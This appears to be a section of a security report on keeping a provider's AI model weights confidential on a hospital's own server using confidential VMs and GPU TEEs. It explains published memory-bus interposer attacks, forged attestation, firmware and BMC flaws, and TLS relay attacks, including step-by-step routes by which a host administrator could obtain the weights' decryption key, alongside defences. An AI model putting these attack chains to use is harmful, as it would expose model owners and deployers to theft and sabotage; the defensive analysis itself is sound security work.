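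Developers that serve a model from their own data centres can watch for customers who seem to be collecting training data. In the hospital, the provider can't read the prompts, so any detection or limit has to run inside the guest image. Any limit also has to keep its count when the VM restarts, or a host administrator could reset it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list defence against this kind of extraction as a requirement for keeping a model confidential, but a TEE doesn't provide it.

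A host administrator can make the model unavailable by cutting the power, blocking the network or refusing to start the VM. In the container mode, they can also delete the pod or stop Kubernetes from placing it on a server, according to NVIDIA. None of this directly reveals the weights, but repeated outages might lead the provider to loosen its release policy or let the hospital's staff log in to fix the problem. The provider can prepare by agreeing on a way to diagnose faults without access to the VM.

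### Which powers does the host administrator lose?

The table compares an ordinary server with a confidential VM that works as designed.

| Power on an ordinary server | With a confidential VM |
|---|---|
| Read decrypted weights in processor memory | Removed |
| Read GPU memory through the host or the management controller | Removed |
| Log in to the system that runs the model | Removed, if the guest image allows no login |
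| Obtain the decryption key | Moved to the key service's administrators |
| Change the software that handles the weights | Moved to those who build the guest image and approve its measurements |
| Copy the encrypted weights | Remains |
| Read the model's logs | Remains, for whatever the guest image sends out |
| Query the model | Remains, for anyone with an account |
| Restart the server, disconnect it or switch it off | Remains |
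| Open the server and touch the hardware | Remains |

Moving a power protects the weights only if it goes to someone outside the host administrators' control.

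## What can an attacker with physical access to the server do?

An attacker who can open the server and has root access to its host has a realistic chance of getting the key that decrypts the weights. Since 2024, university researchers have published at least five attacks on the memory protection behind processor TEEs, using equipment that cost between $10 and about $1,000. None of these five targets the GPU, but a weight thief doesn't need to attack it. The key broker relies on the processor's evidence, and an attacker who can read or alter the processor's memory can forge that evidence.

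### What the chip makers promise

Nertney's 2023 white paper set a physical security goal for the H100 that interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory should not leak data or code. DDR is the standard type of server memory and comes on modules that plug into the motherboard. The white paper excluded "sophisticated physical attacks" but didn't explain which attacks count as sophisticated.

On PCIe, NVIDIA could pursue this goal itself, because its own hardware and software encrypt the traffic. It doesn't control how DDR memory is protected, which the white paper leaves to the processor's maker. AMD and Intel both consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope for their products. NVIDIA's 2026 reference design no longer distinguishes between basic and sophisticated attacks, and lists physical attack among the things it doesn't protect against.

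### How encrypted memory reveals repeats

Intel's server processors encrypt a confidential VM's memory with a method called AES-XTS, and AMD's use a similar one. For a 16-byte block *P* stored at address *a*, the ciphertext is

*C = AES_K(P ⊕ Tₐ) ⊕ Tₐ*

where *K* is a secret key and *Tₐ* is a value computed from the address. Because of *Tₐ*, the same data produces different ciphertexts at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so a program that writes the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext twice. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

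Suppose a program writes the digits of a secret number (3, 7, 3 and 3) one after another to the same address. The ciphertexts in this table are invented and shortened.

| Digit written | Deterministic encryption | Encryption with a fresh value each time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9F2C | 41D0 |
| 7 | 58B1 | C97E |
| 3 | 9F2C | 0A63 |
| 3 | 9F2C | E518 |

An observer of the middle column can't decrypt 9F2C, but can see that the first, third and fourth digits are equal. If they learn some other way that the first digit is 3, they also know the other two. With enough known values, they can build a dictionary for that address and translate everything the program writes there without learning *K*.

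The last column shows no repeats because each encryption includes a number that has never been used before, as on the link between the confidential VM and the GPU. Processor memory could be encrypted this way too, but the processor would have to store each block's number to decrypt the block later. With an 8-byte counter for each 64-byte block, a terabyte of memory would need another 125 gigabytes for counters, and the processor would have to fetch counters as well as data. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up the stronger method when it moved SGX from PCs to servers and raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

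The same change removed protection against replays. An old ciphertext put back at its original address decrypts correctly, and the processor can't detect that it is out of date. An attacker can therefore record memory traffic to exploit repeated ciphertexts, or tamper with the traffic to replay old data.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that exploits repeats in encrypted memory traffic. They used an interposer to record the traffic of DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. They attacked SGX and TDX on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel also lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

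Chuang and colleagues built a set-up for spying on the memory bus for less than $1,000 by buying outdated test equipment second-hand. Such a set-up had been expected to cost about $170,000, a figure from *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019). In that paper, Lee and colleagues spied on programs by following the memory addresses the programs used, which processors leave unencrypted.

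The attackers also needed control of the host's operating system. Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels in total, to run TDX or SGX. The interposer could record only one channel, so the attackers had to make the host place the data they wanted there. A host administrator at the hospital already has this control. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of TEE.fail as a "three-minute attack".

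The team's most valuable find was the processor-specific key that certifies an Intel server's attestation key. They recovered it by recording a single signature. The standard way of making such a signature uses the private key *d* and a new secret random number *k*:

*s = (z + rd) / k* mod *n*

Here *z* is the hash of the signed message, *n* is a public constant, and *r* and *s* are the two numbers that make up the signature. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

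*d = (sk − z) / r* mod *n*

Signing software speeds up calculations with *k* by splitting it into short pieces and looking up a stored result for each piece in a table. Memory encryption hides the stored results, but each has its own recognisable ciphertext. If the table has 16 entries, matching one lookup to its entry reveals four bits of *k*, so 64 matches reveal all of a 256-bit *k*.

The server this key was taken from had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a provider checking the server's security updates would have accepted it. With the key, the team could sign false evidence for unprotected software running on any processor.

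They then tried this on dstack, a toolkit for confidential VMs from Phala, where Yin and Wang work. They obtained a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer and presented it as their own. Two applications, a server for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's checks while running outside any TEE. The team didn't have to break NVIDIA's cryptography or take a key from a GPU, because a real GPU had signed the GPU evidence and only the CPU's evidence was false.

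Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from the OpenSSL library while it ran inside a confidential VM on an AMD server. They don't report stealing an attestation key from the server. AMD had added a feature to Zen 5 that hides a confidential VM's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide it from someone recording the memory bus.

### The attacks before and after it

BadRAM, disclosed in 2024, made a memory module report the wrong size, so that two addresses led to the same memory cells. An attacker could then use an unprotected address to reach data that the processor was supposed to isolate. The equipment costs $10, according to SecurityWeek. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on the attack, says Intel and AMD have since released software fixes.

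The same group then built Battering RAM, an interposer for the older DDR4 memory, for about $50. It behaves like an ordinary connection at start-up, so a check that runs only then finds nothing wrong. According to its designers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), it later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. At about the same time, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue built WireTap, another DDR4 attack, which recorded traffic without changing it. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the two interposers at $50 to $1,000. TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to DDR5.

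A stronger attack followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a DDR5 interposer that makes the memory module discard selected writes without the processor detecting it. The old data stays in memory and still decrypts correctly, so the processor keeps using it. The parts cost $159 per interposer in a batch of ten, excluding labour and research.

DDRop is also harder to notice than TEE.fail. The TEE.fail interposer had to slow the memory down so that old laboratory equipment could keep up, whereas DDRop runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The attacker needs physical access only once and can do the rest through software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, and that earlier attacks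 only read data.

On Intel TDX, the team discarded the writes that should have cleared a table controlling access to memory, and thereby gained access to addresses they should not have been able to reach. They used this in two ways:

- **Reading a victim's memory:** They switched another confidential VM into debug mode and read its memory unencrypted. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of working. They then restored the original settings, so the VM kept running and its attestation stayed the same.
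- **Forging a measurement:** They started a confidential VM of their own and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed evidence containing the false measurement.

The debug-mode attack works only with TDX's default memory protection, called logical integrity. An optional mode, cryptographic integrity, prevents this attack but not the forged measurement.

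| Attack | Disclosed | Affected systems | Equipment | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP, since fixed | $10 | Makes two addresses lead to the same memory |
| WireTap | 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Records repeated ciphertexts |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | $50 | Redirects addresses while the server is running |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records repeated ciphertexts |
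| DDRop | 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discards writes, leaving old data in place |

### Would a thief go after the weights or the key?

Stealing the data key *D*, which decrypts the copy of the weights on the hospital's disks, is much more practical than reading them from memory traffic.

Reading the weights directly is difficult because an interposer can reach them only while the confidential VM loads them through DDR memory. During inference they stay in HBM, inside the GPU package. Repeated ciphertexts reveal little during loading. At one byte per weight, a 16-byte block holds 16 weights and has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many for a dictionary. The loader also doesn't need to write the same block to the same address repeatedly. An interposer that covers one channel of 16 would capture only a small part of the model.

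Repeated ciphertexts reveal more when the processor runs the model itself, because it keeps writing new intermediate results to the same addresses. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used them to infer the weights of neural networks inside a processor's TEE. The goal was to reproduce what the network does, which doesn't require recovering every original weight. This is a reason to be careful about running a valuable small model on a processor without a GPU, but it isn't evidence that the method works on a trillion-weight model in HBM.

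A thief has at least three ways to get *D*.

**An attacker can use a stolen attestation key** to get *D* from the broker. They extract the key from an Intel server, as in TEE.fail, and sign evidence stating that the approved guest image is running in a confidential VM. They include their own public key in this evidence and add a genuine GPU report containing the broker's nonce. The broker encrypts *D* with that public key, and the attacker decrypts it. The attacker can use an attestation key from one server on another. The key keeps working until Intel revokes its certificate and the verifier learns of the revocation, which can take weeks at an air-gapped site.

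With DDRop, the thief can **forge a measurement** by starting a modified guest image on the hospital's own server and giving it the approved image's launch measurement. The later measurement registers are unlikely to expose the change, because the modified image can enter the approved hashes into them. The evidence could then meet all six conditions of the example release policy. These include the check that binds the GPU report to the processor's evidence, because the modified image can put any value into the field used for that check. The broker would then send *D* to the modified image, which would pass it to the thief.

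**Read the approved VM's memory.** DDRop's debug-mode attack could reveal *D* while the VM is loading the weights. Erasing *D* promptly leaves less time for this, but the host controls when the VM runs, and an administrator can restart the server to repeat the loading. The VM also holds the keys for its traffic with the GPU. An administrator who had recorded the encrypted weights passing through the bounce buffer might be able to decrypt the recording with those keys, even after *D* was erased.

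The first two methods leave a trace because the broker logs an extra key release. A provider that sees two releases when the model has started only once should investigate. But a thief could wait for planned maintenance, when another release looks normal, or cause a crash and let the broker release the key to the modified image instead. The third method needs no extra release, and DDRop's clean-up leaves the VM's attestation unchanged.

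These are inferences from what the researchers demonstrated. There appears to be no public account of anyone stealing a proprietary model's weights in this way, and neither team tested a key broker that releases model weights. But both teams showed that an attacker could pass attestation, which is what the broker requires.

AMD servers are less exposed to a stolen attestation key, since TEE.fail didn't recover one from AMD, but the VM's own keys are still at risk. A confidential VM uses a private key to receive *D*, and Chuang and colleagues took a similar key from a program protected by Intel's SGX. An attacker who did the same to the hospital's VM could intercept the broker's reply and decrypt it. De Meulemeester and colleagues also found that DDRop interferes with AMD's confidential VMs, but they describe forged evidence only for Intel TDX.

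The key service could be an even better target. The SGX program that Chuang and colleagues attacked belonged to Secret, a blockchain network whose servers all share one master key. They extracted one server's private key and used it to obtain the master key. If a provider ran its on-site key service in a processor TEE and gave every customer the same wrapping key, an interposer at one hospital could expose the models at every customer's site. This is another reason to give each site its own wrapping key and keep it in an HSM.

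### "Out of scope"

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. It gave the same answer to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel said TEE.fail doesn't change its position that such attacks are out of scope. It also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable.

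The companies have a reasonable technical case, because a processor can't easily protect memory modules, sockets and wiring made by other companies. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's post, argued that protecting a whole machine would need anti-tamper mechanisms like those in HSMs, and that TEEs remain valuable against malicious software on the same system. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, likewise says that the TEEs withstand an attacker who controls the operating system but not cheap physical attacks.

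Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that secure enclaves are supposed to address. Customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the company running the machine, and that company's staff have physical access to it. Chuang and colleagues also note that chip makers designed server TEEs for data centres where the operator provides physical security, but many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator.

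For a model in the hospital's building, Schneier's objection is the stronger one. A large cloud company can give server-room access and root access to different people, and it could lose many customers if its staff tampered with machines. In a hospital, the same few people may have both kinds of access. The chip makers state clearly enough that their protections exclude physical attacks, but that excludes attacks by some of the people from whom the provider most wants to protect the weights.

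The attacker may not be a hospital employee. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list contractors, people who tamper with equipment during delivery, and authorities that can legally compel access. A provider sending weights to another country should take such authorities seriously, because physical security and honest staff can't stop an official with a court order.

### What about the GPU package?

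There appears to be no published attack that reads weights from the HBM of a data-centre GPU or extracts the private key from its fuses. Memory inside the package is hard to probe, which makes an attack expensive but not necessarily impossible, and an attacker who succeeded on an H100 or a B200 could probably read the weights.

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered neural-network weights from the smaller GPUs on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which run models inside devices such as robots and cameras. They did this without opening the chip, by measuring the electromagnetic signals it gives off as it calculates. The attack shows that a GPU's package doesn't hide everything that happens inside. An attacker would find this much harder on an H100 running a large language model, because the chip performs far more calculations at once and the model has vastly more weights.

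The RTX PRO 6000 encrypts its external memory, but a provider should ask whether the encryption is deterministic and whether it detects old data.

A thief would be more likely to attack the CPU's memory than the GPU's, because the equipment for doing so is cheap, the research is public, and a mistake is unlikely to destroy a GPU.

### Fixing the memory

The lasting solution is memory encryption that uses fresh values, detects old data, and is fast and affordable enough for servers. Chuang and colleagues say this needs more research. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes a partial solution in which the processor and the memory modules authenticate their traffic to each other. Each module would have its own certified key, and the processor and module would agree on a new shared key whenever the server started or someone replaced a module. This would prevent an interposer from tampering with the traffic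 undetected. But the design needs new memory modules as well as new processors, so it can't protect a server that the hospital buys today.

Software can hide some repeated ciphertext in the meantime. One proposal, quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's post, is to put a changing 64-bit counter into each 128-bit block before encrypting it. This halves the space available for data, which would be wasteful for a terabyte of weights but acceptable for the few kilobytes that hold keys. A provider can do this for its own guest image but not for Intel's attestation software, from which TEE.fail extracted its key. The counter also wouldn't by itself stop DDRop from discarding writes.

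On Intel servers, the provider can also ask the hospital to use cryptographic integrity, which blocks DDRop's debug-mode attack. An attacker could still use forged measurements, so this setting alone doesn't make an unguarded server safe.

### Guarding the room

Because the chips can't stop these attacks, the provider has to keep attackers away from the hardware or find out quickly when they reach it. It could put the server in a locked rack whose keys the hospital's IT staff don't hold, with cameras that send their recordings to the provider or another party it trusts. Numbered seals on the case would show whether someone had opened it, if someone independent checks them. The provider should also inspect the memory modules before the server is first turned on, because an interposer could arrive with the server or in a spare part.

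TEE.fail and DDRop both require control of the host's software and physical access to its hardware. The hospital can therefore make an attack harder by ensuring that nobody with root access can enter the server room alone, and that the people who maintain the hardware have no root access. A thief would then need an accomplice. This control is somewhat weaker against DDRop, because the person with physical access needs to help only once, for a few minutes.

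A power cut is a useful warning sign of tampering, because fitting a device between a memory module and its socket normally requires switching the server off. This also erases the confidential VM's keys, so the broker has to release *D* again before the thief can get it from that server. The provider can require an inspection after every unexplained shutdown and withhold *D* until someone has checked the seals and looked inside. This keeps the model out of service for longer, and it works only if the provider, not the hospital, decides when the inspection is complete.

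Many servers have a switch that detects when someone opens the case, but it usually reports to the management controller, which the host administrators run, so a dishonest administrator could delete the alert. To prevent this, the signal would have to go to a device that the provider controls, such as an HSM that stops releasing keys once the case has been opened.

A sealed enclosure that erases its secrets when someone breaks in would be stronger still, and is close to what RAND wants for the most dangerous models. Hardware security modules (HSMs) already work this way, but they are small and produce little heat. An eight-GPU H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so its enclosure would have to remove that heat without leaving an opening for a probe.

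Chip makers sell physical protection for other markets. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports that in November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant Versal chips, designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. These are specialised processors for embedded systems. AMD didn't announce the same protection for the server processors that run confidential VMs.

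### Lists of known machines and proof of location

Chuang and colleagues recommend limiting the use of stolen attestation keys by releasing secrets only to named processors in places known to be secure, or by requiring proof that a machine is in a trusted data centre. Several blockchain projects are adopting these measures.

Accepting attestations only from a list of named processors would stop an attacker who extracted an attestation key from a second-hand server at home. The list would not stop an attacker who extracted the key from the hospital's own server, which is on the list, or used DDRop on that server.

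Proof of location is needed because ordinary attestation identifies hardware and software but doesn't show where they are. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that attributes a weakness in attested connections to attestation's focus on software integrity over location.

A trusted company could provide the proof by signing a statement that a particular processor is in its building. The provider could also measure how quickly the machine replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after *t* seconds came from no farther away than

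*ct / 2*

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within one millisecond places the machine within 150 kilometres. That could expose a server in another country, but it can't distinguish the locked rack from a workbench in the next room. If the machine needs ten milliseconds to prepare its signed answer, the limit grows to 1,500 kilometres.

Proof of location can be valuable in a public cloud because it shows that the machine is behind the cloud company's guards and locks. It helps much less in the hospital's building, because the person signing the statement might work for the hospital, and a malicious administrator would attack the server where the provider expects it to be.

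## Which firmware, protocol and side-channel weaknesses remain?

A host administrator can attack the server using software alone, because they control the hypervisor, the host's firmware and the bounce buffers. There appears to be no published software attack that copies weights out of a data-centre GPU in confidential mode. But researchers have broken into confidential VMs and forged their attestation using only administrator rights on the host, and either attack would give a thief the data key *D*. The processor's flaws therefore matter more to the provider than the GPU's.

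### Leaks around the GPU's encrypted data

Gu and colleagues examined six data paths between the confidential VM and an H100. On the five they could assess, NVIDIA's software encrypts or signs the contents but often leaves queue positions, headers and completion signals in memory that the host can read and write.

| Route | What the host can learn | What the host might change |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the GSP, which manages the GPU | Queue positions, and the type of some requests | The order of requests, or whether the GPU repeats or skips one |
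| Small memory transfers through the GSP | Roughly how large a transfer is, from its timing | Nothing found |
| Reports of memory faults | That a fault has occurred | Nothing found |
| Commands that move memory pages | The fixed start-up commands and their queue | Where SEC2 looks for its next commands |
| Commands that erase freed memory | Which commands the driver sends | The signal that erasure has finished |
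| CUDA, which carries the weights | Unknown | Unknown |

The leak in the first row comes from unencrypted headers, which show how many places in the queue a request takes up. Few types of request are long enough to take up several places, so this number helps identify the long ones. The team matched the requests they captured against 1,588 command types in NVIDIA's software development kit.

The host could redirect SEC2 to commands of the attacker's choosing, but the danger is probably limited because SEC2 checks each set of commands against a keyed hash and should reject any that the driver didn't sign. Gu and colleagues therefore count this as a partial loss of integrity.

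A false "finished" signal could make the driver treat a block of GPU memory as erased while it still held old data. An administrator would need another flaw to read that data, because it would remain behind the GPU's firewall and a full reset erases the memory. Newer drivers sign erasure commands with a separate key and create a second key that is still unused. Gu and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA may eventually use the second key to encrypt the commands.

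GPUThor, which appeared in August 2026, is a Rowhammer attack on GPUs. Rowhammer attacks access some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that GPUThor gets past the memory's error correction on NVIDIA workstation cards and gives the attacker root access to the host. It is a bigger concern on ordinary servers, where it could turn someone with permission to use a GPU into a host administrator. The hospital's administrators already have root access, and they can't run their own programs on a GPU that belongs to a confidential VM. The affected cards also use GDDR6 memory, not the HBM in an H100 or B200.

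Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper mentions neither a reply nor a fix. They recommend encrypting the queue metadata, and either making every request take the same time or adding random delays. The provider should assume the leaks remain until NVIDIA documents a fix. None of the leaks exposes weights by itself. The larger uncertainty is the CUDA route, which the team couldn't inspect.

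### Flaws in the processor

An attacker who breaks into the confidential VM can take *D* from it without attacking the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies that found flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four that found flaws in Intel's TDX.

**EntrySign** (2025) attacks microcode, the small programs that control how a processor carries out instructions. AMD can replace microcode with signed updates, but Google researchers found that its signature check relied on a weak substitute for a hash function, which let them construct different microcode that passed the check. A host administrator could use this to change how the processor behaves while it runs a confidential VM.

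AMD corrected the signature check with new microcode, and its new security firmware let attestation show whether a server had the correction. Without that firmware, a provider would have had to trust the hospital's claim that its server had the new microcode.

**RMPocalypse** (2025) attacks SEV-SNP during start-up. The processor keeps a table of which VM owns each page of memory, and uses it to keep the hypervisor out of confidential VMs' pages. The table also protects the pages it is stored in, but during start-up it isn't yet complete enough to do so. Schlüter and Shinde of ETH Zurich found that the host could write to the table during this period, and that one false entry was enough to undermine the protection of VMs started later. They could switch a VM into debug mode and forge attestation. AMD released firmware updates in October 2025, with some updates for embedded processors planned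 for later.

Two slightly older attacks needed fixes in different places. CacheWarp made an AMD processor lose selected writes to a confidential VM's memory, much as DDRop does with hardware, and AMD fixed it with a microcode update. In Heckler, the host sent a confidential VM interrupts, signals that make a processor stop and run a special routine, at moments when that routine would damage the VM's data. Linux developers fixed the problem in the kernel, which is part of the guest image.

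| Attack | Published | What a host administrator gains | Where the fix goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | 2024 | Can undo selected writes inside the VM | AMD microcode |
| Heckler | 2024 | Can change the VM's data through interrupts | The guest image's Linux kernel |
| EntrySign | 2025 | Can load their own microcode | AMD microcode and security firmware |
| RMPocalypse | 2025 | Can read the VM's memory and forge its attestation | AMD firmware |

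All four attacks require control of the host but no hardware tools. The provider can fix a Heckler-type flaw by shipping a new image and withdrawing approval for the old one. To fix the other three, the provider relies on the hospital's staff to install an update, which a dishonest administrator has good reason not to do.

The release policy has to make them install it. The example policy for the hospital has six conditions, and none of them sets a version for the processor's firmware. An AMD server that was still vulnerable to RMPocalypse could meet equivalents of all six. The policy therefore needs a seventh:

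*7. The processor's microcode and security firmware are versions that the provider has approved, and include all fixes for known attacks on confidential VMs.*

An administrator can't easily fake the firmware version. AMD's processors derive the attestation signing key from the chip's secret and its firmware version, so a server with old firmware doesn't have the new version's key. On Intel servers, the verifier compares the processor's firmware level with Intel's list of current levels.

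An administrator who exploited a flaw before it was patched still has *D* and can use it to decrypt any copy of the file they kept. Researchers usually give a chip maker months to prepare an update before they publish, and during that time a vulnerable server can pass every check. These four flaws now have patches, but new ones keep appearing, so a provider should expect another.

### Management controllers and the firmware supply chain

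These processor attacks require control of the host, and a flaw in the baseboard management controller (BMC) can give that control to someone who doesn't work for the hospital. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and built nine working exploits.

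TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that in 2026 the security company runZero found more than a dozen new flaws in baseboard management controllers (BMCs) from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. The company's scans found 86,000 BMCs reachable from the internet and 120,000 on internal networks. In September, runZero's *Lights Out* disclosed critical flaws in the open-source BMC software OpenBMC that let an attacker bypass the login or gain higher privileges.

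In October 2026, the firmware-security company Eclypsium published work with NVIDIA on what an attacker could do from this position. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes the work as demonstrating that compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Eclypsium was concerned about sabotage, and its report warns that a subtle change could lead a model to recommend insecure code, such as code with weakened certificate checks (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*).

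A server may verify the weights file when it loads the model, but the weights then stay in processor or GPU memory for weeks. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a privileged component can change them "after the normal verification steps have completed". A component that can write to that memory can usually read it too, so it could also steal the weights.

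Attestation wouldn't detect such a change, because it records measurements only at start-up. Confidential mode defends against it by stopping the host and the BMC from accessing the memory. The guest image could also hash the weights at intervals and compare each hash with the original. This would detect sabotage but not theft, because copying the weights doesn't alter them.

Whether attestation detects compromised firmware depends on the component:

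| Compromised component | Does attestation detect it? | What the attacker gains in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller | No | Control of the host, but no direct access to the weights |
| Hypervisor or host operating system | No | A position for attacking the processor, but no direct access |
| Processor microcode or security firmware | Usually, unless the flaw lets the attacker forge evidence | Possibly the VM's memory, including *D* |
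| GPU firmware | Yes if someone has altered it, and secure boot should reject it first | Possibly the weights in GPU memory |
| Guest image | Yes, if the change was there at start-up | The weights |

The two "no" answers follow from confidential computing's design, which treats the host as hostile, so the evidence doesn't need to show that the host is healthy. This works as long as the processor and the GPU keep the host out. An attacker with a working exploit for the processor can use a compromised BMC to get the access the exploit requires, and the provider sees nothing unusual in the evidence.

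Altered firmware could also arrive with a new server or a spare part. The provider's checks on GPU and processor firmware won't detect a compromised BMC, because the confidential VM's evidence doesn't cover BMC firmware. The hospital can check that firmware with the server maker's tools before connecting the machine. The provider can require this check in the contract, but it would have to trust the hospital's report of the result.

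BMC makers fix these flaws one product at a time, and the hospital has to install each update. Confidential mode already removes the worst consequence for the weights. The hospital can reduce the remaining risk by putting its BMCs on a separate network that only a few people can reach.

### Relay attacks on attested connections

A flaw reported in 2026 concerns the connection over which a machine sends its attestation evidence. Many systems send it over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two ends agree on secret session keys and the server proves its identity. *Attested TLS* adds attestation evidence, so the other end also learns what hardware and software the server is running.

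In a relay attack, an adversary between the two endpoints presents genuine evidence from one machine as if it came from another. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) traces this to a general problem, which is that a valid identity and valid evidence aren't enough if they belong to different endpoints.

Sardar (2026), whose team at TU Dresden found the flaw, describes two versions of it. In one, the evidence contains only a nonce, so the adversary forwards the nonce to a genuine machine and returns that machine's response. The hospital's release protocol already prevents this, because REPORTDATA also contains a hash of the VM's public key.

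The other version of the attack defeats that protection if the matching private key leaks. The adversary obtains from the genuine machine evidence that identifies the public key, then uses the private key to complete the handshake in that machine's place. The key can leak through a bug in the program, or because someone created it outside the TEE and sent it in at start-up.

CoCoS, a confidential computing system for AI, had this weakness on both AMD and Intel processors. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected. According to the entry, the evidence was tied to a temporary key but not to the TLS channel, so anyone with the key could relay or divert the connection. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and classes the attack as complex and requiring local access.

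An administrator of the hospital's server could exploit the missing binding if they had obtained the private key of the VM running image 7. They would open one connection to that VM and another to the key broker. The broker sends a nonce, which the administrator passes to the VM, and the VM returns genuine evidence containing its public key. The administrator forwards the evidence to the broker, which accepts it, encrypts *D* with that public key and sends the result to the administrator, who can decrypt it.

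The repair is to include something that belongs to only one connection. Both ends of a TLS connection can calculate a value *E* from its session keys, and the VM can add that value to the hash:

*REPORTDATA = H(nonce ‖ public key ‖ E ‖ GPU report)*

The administrator now has two connections with different session keys. The VM's evidence contains the value for its connection to the administrator, which doesn't match the value for the broker's connection. The broker therefore refuses, even though the administrator has the private key. Proposals of this kind send the evidence after the handshake because the VM can't calculate *E* until the two ends have agreed on session keys. The broker should also send *D* inside that TLS connection, so that someone who has only the VM's private key can't decrypt a recording of the reply.

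Researchers have proposed several ways to build such a check:

- TLSLatch, the design in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, ties the evidence to the current connection without changes to the application, its certificates or its TLS library. Its designers tested it on a confidential VM that uses a Hygon processor, not one from AMD or Intel.
- *PRA-TLS* (2026) checks that the evidence comes from the same machine as the program receiving the request. Two protected programs on one machine can derive the same secret key. One encrypts the nonce and the other decrypts it, which fails if an adversary has relayed the request to a different machine.
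- *TEE Anchor* (2026) confirms which organisation a machine belongs to. This addresses diversion, in which an adversary steers a connection to another machine that passes attestation but whose hardware they can tamper with.

Binding the evidence to a connection wouldn't stop a diversion by itself, because the other machine would have its own valid connection and evidence. The provider's list of approved chips stops a diversion unless the other machine's chip is also on the list.

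Accounts disagree about how fundamental the flaw is. SC Media reports that the researchers tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection and that none prevented relays. The affected products it names include Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. Anjuna replies in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one kind of protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself, and that a better binding would fix it.

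Anjuna sells a product that it says already contains the fix, so it has an interest in this reading, but the reading is probably right. The team named its work after failures *within* the handshake, and *TEE Anchor* also says that evidence sent after the handshake should prevent relays. If the seven methods all add their evidence during the handshake, their failure doesn't show that a later check would fail.

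According to Sardar, three draft internet standards still have the flaw, so anyone who adopts them unchanged will have it too. A provider that writes its own broker can fix it now by adding the session value, generating the private key inside the VM and never reusing that key. In July 2026, Sardar was also preparing to disclose five more vulnerabilities, three rated 9.1 and two rated 7.5.

### What timing and transfer sizes reveal

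NVIDIA's threat model excludes side channels, which leak information through by-products of a computation, such as how long it takes or how much data it moves. A side channel endangers the weights only if its by-product changes when the weights change.

Encryption hides a file's contents but not its length, which can give clues to the model's architecture. An administrator who sees a one-terabyte weights file on the hospital's disks can guess that the model has about a trillion weights at one byte each, or two trillion at four bits each. Transfers through the bounce buffer might reveal more. If the loader copies one matrix at a time, a 16,000-by-16,000 matrix stored at one byte per weight appears as a 256-megabyte transfer, and the number of such transfers hints at the number of layers.

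The sequence of copy sizes might be useful to a competitor, but it doesn't reveal the values in the matrices, because two models with the same design would produce the same sequence even if every weight differed. Watching for longer wouldn't reveal them either. The provider can hide most of the pattern by padding the file and copying it in equal-sized blocks that ignore matrix boundaries.

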